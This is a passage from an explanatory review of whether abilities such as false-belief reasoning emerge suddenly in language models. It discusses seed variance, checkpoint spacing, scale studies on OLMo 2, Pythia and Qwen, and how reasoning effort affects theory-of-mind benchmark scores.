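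The horizontal axis also affects how sudden a change looks. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a "phase transition" in Pythia 1B, whose accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The rise takes up just over 1% of the width of a linear axis, where it looks vertical, but almost 30% of a logarithmic axis that starts at the first training step. The change was early and fast, but it was hardly instantaneous, since the number of training tokens increased about thirtyfold while it happened.

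### Two clusters of training runs

Testing more model sizes and items can't show whether another training run would have produced the same curve. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models at each size from 200 seeds for addition and 250 for counting. The addition task used numbers of up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. The counting task used sequences of up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test.

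The smallest models all failed on the longer additions. At larger sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that solved most of the problems and one that solved few. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the average over seeds rose more smoothly because the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually. When the researchers followed single seeds across sizes in the counting task, seed 93 produced a sharp jump and seed 205 a nearly straight line. Using the same seed number doesn't give models of different sizes related starting points, so each of these curves is a series of separate draws.

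Training only one model per size can make a gradual trend look like a jump. Suppose that in a hypothetical false-belief study, a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 50%, and the chance that a run succeeds is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% at five model sizes. The average score over many seeds is then 54, 62, 70, 78 and 86%, which is a straight line. But among researchers who train one model per size, 57% will see a single jump from 50% to 90%, and they will disagree about where it is. Another 41% will see scores that rise and fall.

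A continuous score doesn't necessarily remove the clusters. Zhao and colleagues rescored the additions by the loss on the worst token of each answer, and the runs still formed two groups. This is evidence that threshold scoring doesn't explain every jump.

There was also a real threshold. A cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers or, in the experiment on width, two attention heads (the units that pick out relevant earlier tokens). Successful runs became the majority only at larger sizes, so most single runs would suggest a later threshold. One failed run therefore doesn't show that a model of that size can't learn the task.

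To test larger models, Zhao and colleagues took the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 random restarts for the main comparisons.

| Share of MMLU in the training text | Results for the 0.5-billion model |
|---|---|
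| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All runs around or above 25% |

With 10% MMLU, the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25% or higher. The smaller model's loss on the questions also formed two clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (*p* < 0.001). Loss on the training text formed only one.

This is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning than it may seem. Guessing gives 25%, so the runs near 0% had failed to produce a valid answer letter, and the split mainly reflects whether a run learned the answer format. The restarts also kept most of the original network, so they don't show how much complete training runs would differ.

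An experiment on grammar is closer to the false-belief problem because a model that learns the wrong rule makes systematic errors. Models had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fitted both the correct rule and a simpler one that moves the first auxiliary verb. Three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the simpler rule. A model tested on false-belief tasks could similarly learn to always name the object's real location.

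Finding such clusters takes many runs. If a cluster contains a tenth of all runs, the ten runs per size in PolyPythias would include none from that cluster about one time in three.

### Abrupt changes inside a smooth average

Averages over items can hide changes, as averages over seeds can. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to improve predictions. Researchers measured it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. This difference changed abruptly during training, while total loss showed only a small bump. The difference in log odds between a false-belief story and its control similarly isolates an ability.

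Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for hidden changes without deciding in advance which ability to measure. They trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers and recorded its loss on 5,000 answer tokens every 20 steps. They then estimated how much of each change in loss came from the parameters moving in particular directions, and grouped tokens with similar curves.

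In one group formed by the researchers' method, 97% of the tokens required carrying a digit. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss never gave a share above 51%. The researchers' method also found a breakthrough after step 1,000, when total loss had levelled off, in 35.5% of its groups, while grouping by ordinary loss found none. A model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia gave similar results for grammatical constructions.

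The percentages call for caution because a breakthrough here means the moment when a curve speeds up most, and even a gentle curve has such a moment. The researchers also dropped the tokens whose loss rose along the direction in question, on average nearly half of them. Most importantly, the sudden changes are in one component of the loss, while the model's actual loss on the same tokens often stayed smooth. The study supports the idea that separate skills develop within a smooth curve, but it is weaker evidence that performance on those tokens jumps.

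Other small models also seem to have gone through changes that their loss curves didn't show. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) studied BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. When the researchers suppressed one of its grammatical mechanisms, loss fell gradually, although the model was improving in separate steps, each at a different context length. In the ordinary model these steps seemed to happen together, possibly only because the checkpoints were too far apart. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a change in word statistics that the loss curve doesn't show, but only for one model with 3.6 million parameters.

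A tester who looks for jumps on subsets of items should either define the subsets beforehand or find them in one run and test them in another. Subsets picked from the same results they are tested on can show a jump by chance. If two models guess on 40 two-option stories, the second will get about ten right that the first got wrong, and accuracy on those ten alone goes from 0% to 100%.

### Forecasting when an ability will appear in a run

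If an internal change reliably comes before an ability, it could give warning of a jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that almost all the evidence for such warnings comes from researchers who looked back after the ability had appeared. Howe (2026), however, made predictions in advance in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*.

Howe tested a warning sign for induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting "C" after "A B C A B". Models usually develop an attention head that attends to the previous token before they develop induction, so Howe used that head as the warning sign. In 30 two-layer models that differed only in seed, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning came a median of 975 steps earlier, and the models showed it in almost the same order as they developed induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on training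 loss matched the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice.

Howe turned the warning into a forecast interval 300 steps wide and then tried the method on new runs.

| Test | Forecasts that were right |
|---|---|
| Other seeds, same setup | 15 of 15 |
| Wider model, fewer repetitions in the text | 10 of 10 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 |
| New learning rate, with a revised rule | 5 of 5 |

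The rule needed revision because halving the learning rate more than doubled the time between the warning and the appearance of induction. The ratio of the two steps was more stable, with induction appearing at about 1.19 times the warning step. The revised interval ran from 1.11 to 1.36 times the warning step.

To measure false alarms, Howe trained 33 models that couldn't learn induction, either because their text had no repetitions or because they had too few layers. A suitable warning sign gave no false alarms. But the original sign gave a false alarm in all ten models trained on a language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons. Howe fixed this by also requiring the first traces of induction.

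These results are good, but they cover a narrow case. With no false alarms in 33 runs, the true rate could still be almost 9%, and with five correct forecasts out of five, the true hit rate could be only 55%. The models were tiny, the languages were artificial, and earlier research had already identified the precursor. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor for false-belief reasoning. Public checkpoints are also too far apart for such a test. In the Pythia models Howe examined, induction appeared between two checkpoints whose token counts differ by a factor of about two, while the times in the 30 small models differed by a factor of only 1.3.

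### Common errors and how they look in a plot

| Error | Sign in the plot |
|---|---|
| Too few sizes | The whole rise lies between two neighbouring points |
| Treating versions of a scenario as independent | Curves for two halves of the scenarios differ by more than their error bars allow |
| One run per size | Scores rise and fall from size to size, or the jump moves when someone repeats the training |
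| Equal spacing per token or parameter | An early rise looks vertical but spreads out on a logarithmic axis |
| Accepting a breakpoint without fitting a smooth curve | The breakpoint lies near one end, or moves when the tester leaves out one point |
| Comparing emergence scores from curves of different lengths | A nearly straight curve with many checkpoints ranks above a visible leap with few |
| Mixing training stages or scoring methods | The jump falls exactly where the base models end and the chat models begin, or where the scoring changes |
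| Averaging over opposite trends | The average is flat while the false-belief and true-belief curves cross |
| Choosing items after seeing the results | The jump disappears when the same items are plotted for another run |

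## What false-belief tests show across model sizes

Larger open models do better on false-belief stories than smaller ones, but the gains are modest and uneven. The best evidence comes from Trott and colleagues, who ran the same 192 passages on 41 models in 2026. Another 2026 study reports a sharp boundary between 3 and 7 billion parameters, but on one of its two main tasks the boundary largely disappears when a small model is first given a few solved examples. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish their sizes, so tests of those models provide little evidence about scale.

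### The same passages on 41 models

Trott and colleagues tested several sizes of Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5, and one size each of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). Of the 41 models, 21 were post-trained. For each passage, the researchers calculated the log odds between the start and end locations.

To test whether a model was sensitive to what the character knew, the researchers fitted two mixed-effects regressions to its log odds. Both included the verb and the order in which the passage mentions the locations, but only one included the character's knowledge. They counted the model as sensitive if including the character's knowledge clearly improved the fit. They used a stricter cutoff than the usual 5% because, with 41 models, 5% would produce about two false positives by chance. Fourteen models (34%) passed, and all 14 shifted towards the right location.

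The other 27 models may still have had a weak form of the ability, because the figure of 34% is a kind of threshold score. The test statistic is twice the difference in log likelihood between the two regressions, and a fifteenth model would have needed a value of about 9.7 to count as sensitive. In a supplementary test of seven larger models, the researchers counted all seven as sensitive, with values above 6. A value of 6 would have failed in the main sample, because the correction for 41 tests is stricter than the correction for seven.

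| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Average of the 41 models | 56.4% |
| Seven larger models, mostly with 70 or 72 billion parameters | 57.8% to 73.4% |
| Best of the 41 (OLMo 2 13B) | 74.5% |
| People | 82.7% |

The researchers tried to predict each model's accuracy from its number of parameters, its number of training tokens and whether it was post-trained. Only the number of parameters had a statistically significant effect. Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an increase in accuracy of about 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. Going from 1 to 32 billion parameters would therefore add about 12 points. The three factors together explained 44% of the variance, so much of the rest could come from other differences between models. OLMo 2 13B did better than both OLMo 2 32B and all seven of the larger models.

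The result for training tokens is only weak evidence that the amount of text doesn't matter. A model's token count depends mostly on its family, and families also differ in their data and design. Comparing checkpoints from a single training run is a better way to separate these effects.

The margin of error for size is probably also too narrow, because many of the 41 models are post-trained versions of others in the sample. When the researchers compared the models' answers passage by passage, models from the same family clustered together.

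### What a test for a breakpoint would need

Trott and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of parameter count. They did not compare it with a step or an S-shaped curve, so their analysis supports the claim that accuracy improves with model size but doesn't test whether the improvement is sharp.

Someone else could run that test. Trott and colleagues promised to publish their data and code on GitHub, and Rivière and colleagues, who used the same log-odds measure, have already published theirs. Qwen 2.5 is the most suitable family, with seven sizes: 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The tester should use only base models and would need to run the 72-billion-parameter one, because Trott and colleagues tested only its post-trained version.

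The passages limit this test more than the models do. The best model in the main sample scores only 24.5 points above guessing, so a realistic test has to detect a step of about 20 points. With six to eight model sizes, that takes about 200 independent items per model. The existing 192 passages come from 12 scenarios and may be equivalent to only about 48 independent items, so the test would need about 50 scenarios. Using the difference in log odds between matched stories might reduce that number.

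### Whether text alone can explain people's answers

The same data bear on an older question in psychology, whether people could learn to reason about beliefs from language alone. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains how the test works. A base model learns only from text, so its log odds measure how strongly the statistics of language favour each location. If the log odds fully account for people's answers, exposure to language could in principle be enough. If the character's knowledge still helps to predict the answers after accounting for the log odds, people probably draw on something else, such as other experience or an innate ability.

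Trott and colleagues predicted the answers of 613 people from a model's log odds, the verb and the order of the locations, then added the character's knowledge as a predictor. This greatly improved the prediction for every model, with test statistics between 123.6 and 195.4, where about 4 would have been significant. The log odds from these models therefore did not fully account for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers.

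This is good evidence about these models but weaker evidence about what can be learned from language in general. Even the best model's log odds explained only 26% of the variance in people's answers across passages. With such a rough predictor, adding the character's knowledge would improve the prediction even if people had learned everything they know about beliefs from language. Larger models predicted people's answers better, so a future model might predict them well enough that the character's knowledge adds nothing. But these models had already trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, which makes it less likely that people learn to reason about beliefs from text alone.

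The verb, by contrast, affected people and the median model about equally. People's odds of choosing the start location were about 2.8 times as high after "thinks" as after a phrase such as "looks for", and the median model's were about 2.9 times as high. The human effect fell almost exactly in the middle of the range across models, so the statistics of language could account for it.

The effect of "thinks" was also stronger in larger models. Scores on a test made up only of false-belief stories ending in "thinks" would therefore rise with model size even if larger models were no more sensitive to what characters know.

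### An early test with logic puzzles

Sileo and Lernould (2023) were among the first to check Kosinski's claim on several model sizes. In *MindGames*, they generated puzzles from epistemic logic, the logic of who knows what. In a classic example, Alice and Bob both have mud on their heads, and each can see only the other's head. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy and asks each whether they are muddy themselves. Both answer that they don't know. Alice can now work out that she is muddy, because if she were clean, Bob would have seen that and known he was muddy.

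The researchers wrote 400 problems for each of four kinds of puzzle and compared the probabilities the models assigned to "True" and "False" as answers. They tested Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and four GPT-3 models. Larger Pythia models did better when the prompt included five solved examples, but size made no difference without examples. The GPT-3 models showed no clear trend. Two researchers who solved a sample of the puzzles averaged 94%.

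Sileo and Lernould concluded that the emergence Kosinski reported did not come from a robust grasp of epistemic logic. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the models could follow simpler stories, since many people who know where John will look for his cat would struggle with the mud puzzle. The puzzles didn't require a large model either. A network with about 44 million parameters reached 83% after training on 11,200 puzzles, possibly with the help of shortcuts. The researchers also point out that a logic program solves every puzzle, though few people would say it has a theory of mind.

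### A boundary between 3 and 7 billion parameters

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) makes the clearest recent claim of a sharp change. In its main behavioural test, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben, and the model completes "Carol thinks the cup is". The researchers varied who painted first so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour.

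Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed this test, and three with about 7 billion passed. The six models came from five families, and only Qwen 2.5 had a model in each group. One of the smaller models was Pythia 2.8B, which was trained on far less text than most newer models.

The small Qwen model also failed only partially, scoring 87% overall with a 28-point gap between the two painting orders. If each order made up half the items, it got nearly everything right in one order and about 73% in the other. A model that always named the last colour would have scored 100% in one and 0% in the other. The small model relied partly on order, but it also had some of the ability that supposedly emerges in larger models.

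With four solved examples in the prompt, the small Qwen model again reached 87%, this time regardless of the order. The researchers acknowledge that the boundary partly reflects how the test draws out the ability. Here the examples removed most of the effect of model size, whereas in *MindGames* they revealed such an effect.

Examples did not remove the gap between the two model sizes on a second task. In this task, the prompt says that Anna believes the cup is blue when it is really red, and the model has to report either the belief or the fact. Examples raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on belief questions to about 95% but made the small model worse. This is better evidence of a real difference between the two sizes, though it comes from one model family.

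For nested beliefs (what Anna thinks Ben thinks), post-training mattered more than size. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B scored 9%, and the post-trained version scored 94%. Base models failed even at 32 billion parameters, but when the prompt guided the 7- and 14-billion-parameter base models through the two steps, they scored 99% and 100%. Comparing a small base model with a large post-trained one would therefore show a large jump that could be mistaken for an effect of scale.

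Steele and colleagues also looked inside the network. They copied a small part of its internal state from one story into another and checked whether the answer changed. This revealed two components:

- A "value slot" stores the colour. Replacing its contents changed the model's answer about reality almost as strongly as its answer about the belief, so this component doesn't determine which of the two the model reports.
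- A "router", at the last word of the question, selects the belief or the fact. Copying it from another story made the model switch between the two colours of its own story in every test case, and the other story's colour never appeared.

Removing the belief router from OLMo 2 7B lowered its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, while removing a random component of the same size had almost no effect. Test scores can't provide this kind of evidence about internal computations. The evidence covers only models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether smaller models lack the router or have a weaker one. The stories are also very simple, and the questions are about what a character believes, not what the character will do.

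### Transparent boxes and the charge of explicit training

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation for Kosinski's results in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to the journal that had published his study. They argued that the "sudden jump in performance in newer models" makes it likely that developers had trained or engineered the models to solve such tasks. They proposed a test with transparent containers, in which a model that has learned the pattern of false-belief stories should wrongly attribute a false belief to someone who can see the contents. Kosinski doesn't appear to have published a reply.

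Pang and colleagues' explanation is possible, since a few thousand training examples can raise scores a lot. But a jump in scores is poor evidence for it, because Kosinski's all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look sudden. The test Pang and colleagues use has a similar weakness, because a model could learn the usual pattern from stories in ordinary text without special training. They also say that models might pass by recognizing patterns.

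Newer models give mixed results on the proposed test. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude on new versions of Ullman's altered stories. In one, Jake finds a see-through shoe box that contains toys but is labelled "nike shoes". GPT-5, R1 and Claude in reasoning mode got full marks. In another, Adu leaves a flower in a transparent bag, and Lin moves the flower to an aquarium while Adu is out. Most of the models answered that Adu would look in the bag when he returned, and only GPT-5 got at least half marks.

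By Pang and colleagues' standard, the same models show signs of explicit training on one story but not the other. The difference in wording between the stories may be a simpler explanation. The flower story doesn't mention Adu looking at either container, and it adds that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the answer is obvious only to someone who pictures the room.

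### Whether reasoning helps

De Haan and colleagues found that all the models passed simple versions of standard false-belief stories, and Grok 3 mini made the only mistake on nested beliefs. With three well-known stories at each level, this test is too easy to separate the models. On seven altered stories, Claude scored about 71% with reasoning and 50% without, but with so few stories, the difference could easily change with another set. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes models more consistent without giving them a new ability.

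Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion with three large benchmarks in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*. HiToM tests nested beliefs, ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a broad range of mental states. Each cell in the table gives accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o and o3 | DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
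|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 60.7%, 74.7% | 69.4%, 54.9% | 55.8%, 48.1% | 58.6%, 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 82.2%, 81.7% | 78.2%, 74.9% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 73.2%, 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 79.7%, 81.8% | 76.3%, 80.1% | 67.4%, 72.9% | 75.4%, 77.5% |

Reasoning raised scores on ToMBench, lowered them slightly on ToMATO and had mixed effects on HiToM. It also changed the apparent effect of size. On HiToM, the larger Qwen3 model beat the smaller one by about 3 points without reasoning and by about 20 with it.

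Gong and colleagues think long reasoning makes models worse at social questions. When they raised o3's reasoning effort from lowest to highest, its HiToM score fell from 83.8% to 69.3%, though its scores on the other two benchmarks changed little.

Part of the problem may be the limit on reply length, which the researchers set at 2,048 tokens (roughly 8,000 characters of English) where they could. R1's wrong answers on HiToM were concentrated between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so the limit may have cut off many replies before the model gave an answer. Such cutoffs could also explain why the smaller Qwen3 model's score rose from 48% to 71% when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

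Whether reasoning helped also depended on the answer format. HiToM normally offers a list of options. When the list was removed, the smaller Qwen3 model scored higher with reasoning (63%) than without it (51%). Gong and colleagues found that when given a list, reasoning models often searched for a justification for each option instead of working through the story.

Another reason for the disagreement is that reasoning can affect performance on false-belief and true-belief stories in opposite ways. De Haan and colleagues reprint 2025 results from Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues on ParaphrasedToMi, a set of reworded classic stories.

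| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini's score on false-belief stories rose from 62.5% to almost perfect, but its average score didn't change because it also more often treated characters as mistaken when they weren't. A test without true-belief controls would have shown a large improvement. More reasoning effort did help o1.

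### Harder tests

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that many leading models often pass tests with short false-belief stories but score below people on benchmarks with longer stories, more characters or dialogue. When the researchers used a separate program to track the events in each story, scores rose substantially. They conclude that a benchmark where this helps may mainly test whether a model can follow events. Larger models could then improve on it without getting better at reasoning about beliefs.

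Averages over many models are less impressive. *CogBattery* (2026) tested 54 models and found a mean score of 77% on false-belief stories and 89% on true-belief stories, while people scored above 98% on both. These averages count every model equally, so they are a poor guide to how the best models perform.

Acting on beliefs is harder than answering questions about them. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan and act to make others hold certain beliefs. The published differences between models on the false-belief tasks imply success rates of about 80% for GPT-5, 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The older, smaller Claude 3 Haiku and 3.5 Haiku almost never succeeded. The models differ in age and training as well as size, and a task that counts only complete success can hide partial progress, so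 the scores fit the pattern of an ability that is absent in small models and present in large ones but don't establish it. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

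## What false-belief tests show during training

Two studies from 2026 tracked false-belief scores during training, mainly in OLMo 2, using the same 192 passages that Trott and colleagues gave to 41 fully trained models. In both studies, the larger models got better at false-belief stories but finished training with poor scores on some of the true-belief controls. Whether an ability seems to emerge therefore depends on which scores you plot.

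### Opposite trends in 17 finished models

Kouwenhoven and colleagues first tested 17 finished models from the OLMo, Gemma, Qwen, Llama and K2 families, most of them in both base and post-trained versions. The models ranged from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of a correct answer and gives a range of plausible values for each effect. Larger models were generally more accurate on the false-belief stories but not on the true-belief ones, so the gap between the two widened with size.

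The wording of the passage's last sentence, which uses either "thinks" (the explicit cue) or an action such as "goes to get" (the implicit cue), had a large effect on accuracy. Compared with the explicit cue, the implicit cue cut the odds of a correct answer by about two-thirds in false-belief stories but multiplied them by about 2.6 in true-belief stories. A model that scored 50% on both kinds of story with the explicit cue would score about 25% on false-belief stories and 72% on true-belief stories with the implicit cue.

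Both changes are shifts towards the object's real location. In this sample the shift was about equally strong at every model size, but Trott and colleagues found that it grew with size. The two samples contain different generations of Gemma and Qwen, which may explain the difference.

### Grammar long before false beliefs

To see when these patterns arise, Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 50 checkpoints from the pretraining of each OLMo 2 model. The checkpoints were evenly spaced, about 80 billion tokens apart for the 7-billion-parameter model and 120 billion apart for the largest. They also tested every available checkpoint of the 7-billion model. Scores varied considerably between neighbouring checkpoints, but the general trend was the same as in the sample of 50.

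They compared false-belief scores with scores on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 grammatical phenomena that tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. They report that OLMo 2 passed 80% on BLiMP after 0.05% of its training tokens but needed 12.5% to rise above chance on the false-belief task. They describe this as 25 times as long, although 12.5 is 250 times 0.05. Their appendix lists the two milestones as 25 billion tokens or less and at least 300 billion, which are roughly 0.6% and 8% of the 7-billion model's pretraining. The 0.05% is therefore probably a slip for 0.5%, but with either figure the model learned grammar much earlier.

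After that, BLiMP scores stayed stable, while false-belief scores fluctuated and later got worse in the 7-billion-parameter model. The first checkpoint above chance is therefore a poor indicator of when an ability emerged, especially since some of 50 noisy scores will exceed chance by luck. The order in which the two abilities appeared also doesn't show that false-belief reasoning depends on grammar, since language models acquire most skills after basic grammar. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude only that grammar may be necessary and that more text alone won't automatically produce theory of mind.

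### One set of answers, several curves

The table gives the accuracy that Kouwenhoven and colleagues report for the four OLMo 2 models at the end of pretraining, followed by several summaries calculated from those figures. Each of the first four rows is based on 48 passages per model.

| | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, implicit | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| False belief, explicit | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
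| True belief, implicit | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| True belief, explicit | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Mean of all four | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| False belief + true belief − 1, implicit | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| False belief + true belief − 1, explicit | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Share of answers naming the start location, implicit | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Share of answers naming the start location, explicit | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

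The first row fits the pattern of emergence, in that the two smaller models fail and accuracy then climbs by 50 points with less than a doubling of parameters. However, that climb only brings the 13-billion model to the level of guessing, and a model that always named the start location would score 1.00 in this row. False-belief accuracy equals the overall share of answers naming the start location plus half the value of "false belief + true belief − 1", which measures how well a model tells the two kinds of story apart. Of the 79-point rise from the 7-billion model to the 32-billion one, about 52 points come from a stronger general preference for the start location and 27 from telling the stories apart.

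Mean accuracy across all four conditions appears to rise smoothly with model size, in steps of 6, 7 and 9 points. This supports the claim that larger models do better on the whole set, but it is weak evidence against a jump because the mean combines opposite trends. Between the smallest and the largest model, false-belief accuracy rose from 27% to 91% while true-belief accuracy fell from 76% to 55%. The first two steps in the mean are also within their margins of error.

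Adding false-belief and true-belief accuracy and subtracting 1 gives the share of false-belief stories in which a model names the start location, minus that share for true-belief stories. A model that ignores what the character knows scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. With the implicit cue, the two smaller models score close to 0, and the results support a difference between them and the two larger models. With the explicit cue, the score rises, dips and rises again as the models get larger, but the dip is well within the margin of error. Across the same four models, the ability therefore seems to emerge abruptly when the story's last sentence gives the implicit cue and unevenly when it gives the explicit one.

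Even the apparent jump with the implicit cue may be partly an effect of the scale. The 7-billion model named the start location in only 2 of 96 answers, both of them in false-belief stories. With so strong a preference for the other location, it had almost no room to show any sensitivity to what the character knows. A difference in log odds is less vulnerable to this problem. After adding half an answer to each count to avoid infinite values, the four models get these differences, in natural logarithms:

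| | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Explicit | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

With the implicit cue, the biggest increase is now between 1 and 7 billion parameters. But the 7-billion model's value of 1.7 has a margin of error of about 3, so we can't tell from these answers at what model size sensitivity rose.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues' strict score makes the rise look even steeper. It counts a story as correct only if the model is right with both cues, so guessing independently on each would succeed a quarter of the time. Given the figures above, the strict false-belief score must be at most 0.04 for the 7-billion-parameter model, between 0.48 and 0.54 for the 13-billion-parameter model and between 0.81 and 0.83 for the largest. The strict true-belief score can't exceed 0.19 for the 13-billion-parameter model or 0.35 for the largest. The researchers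 reasonably insist that a model deserves credit for theory of mind only if it does equally well on both kinds of story, and no OLMo 2 model meets that standard.

All of these summaries are limited by the small number of passages. The 48 passages in each condition may provide only as much information as 12 independent ones, which would raise the margin of error for a score near 50% from 14 to 28 percentage points. The smallest model's score of 0.02 therefore doesn't rule out a weak form of the ability.

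The amount of training text also grows with model size. According to *OLMo 2 32B* (2025), the Allen Institute's announcement of the largest model, that model went through the text collection one and a half times and the 7-billion-parameter model went through it once. With one training run per size, nobody can separate these influences from model size or chance.

### Why Pythia's scores stayed at chance

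Rivière and colleagues tried to separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of training text by comparing OLMo 2 with Pythia, whose models each trained on about 300 billion tokens. They tested the three smaller OLMo 2 models and Pythia models with 14 million, 1 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters.

Averaged over all conditions, scores stayed at chance for Pythia models of every size and for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, even though the latter was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, towards the end of pretraining. In a regression on all the checkpoints, the effect of model size grew with the number of training tokens. The researchers conclude that neither model size nor the amount of training text is enough on its own.

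That fits the data, but the statistical support is weaker than the tiny *p*-value suggests. The extra benefit for a model one standard deviation above average in both size and tokens is less than 2 percentage points, because most checkpoints score near chance. Checkpoints of the same model are also not independent observations. Pythia and OLMo 2 differ in text quality and design, which could explain some of the apparent effect of token count in the regression.

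Accuracy at chance doesn't mean that the Pythia models were guessing. The next table splits the answers as before, using Rivière and colleagues' averages over all the pretraining checkpoints they tested. These averages include many early checkpoints, so they understate what the finished models can do.

| Model | Start location named, explicit | Start location named, implicit | False belief + true belief − 1, both cues |
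|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.43 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

Larger Pythia models named the object's real location more often, which raised their true-belief scores and lowered their false-belief scores by about the same amount, so their overall scores did not improve. All six models also named the start location more often after "thinks", including the four that showed no sensitivity to what the character knew. This effect of the verb can evidently develop without that sensitivity.

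### Where the two studies agree and differ

In both studies, the smallest OLMo 2 model fails, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models do better overall, and the word "thinks" helps on false-belief stories and hurts on true-belief ones. Rivière and colleagues report that the 13-billion-parameter model ends pretraining slightly above chance on implicit false-belief stories, which matches the 0.54 in the first table. Both groups tested the same training runs on the same passages, so their agreement shows that the measurements are reliable, but not that other training runs or stories would give the same result.

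The two studies seem to disagree about when false-belief scores improve. Kouwenhoven and colleagues date the first scores above chance to 12.5% of training, while Rivière and colleagues describe the rise as late. Much of the disagreement could come from how they spaced their checkpoints. On a logarithmic axis from 1 billion to 3.9 trillion tokens, the 12.5% mark lies three quarters of the way along, because only three of about twelve doublings remain. The studies also used different measures, and a model can more easily reach its first score above chance than sustain a rise in accuracy across all four conditions.

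OLMo 2 began to score above chance after 300 to 500 billion tokens, which is about where Pythia's training ended, so Pythia may have failed because it was trained on too few tokens.

Rivière and colleagues saw sudden changes near the end of pretraining in the 13-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on explicit true-belief stories dropped just as its accuracy on implicit false-belief stories rose. In both cases the model's answers shifted towards the start location, so a single change in its general preference could have caused both shifts without any gain in sensitivity to what the character believes.

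It is harder to tell how sudden the changes were, because the checkpoints are logarithmically spaced and a change between two late ones could have taken hundreds of billions of tokens. The checkpoints used by Kouwenhoven and colleagues are better suited to measuring this, since they are evenly spaced, about 100 billion tokens apart for this model. They could also show whether the change came after 4 trillion tokens, where the 7-billion-parameter model's training stopped. If it did, the difference between the two models may be due more to the extra text than to size.

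The scoring rules are more similar than they appear, because both groups check which of the two locations has the higher probability. Kouwenhoven and colleagues add the correction for longer words and the strict score. Rivière and colleagues also report the log odds, which measure how much more probable the chosen location was than the other.

### Knowing where the object is and who moved it

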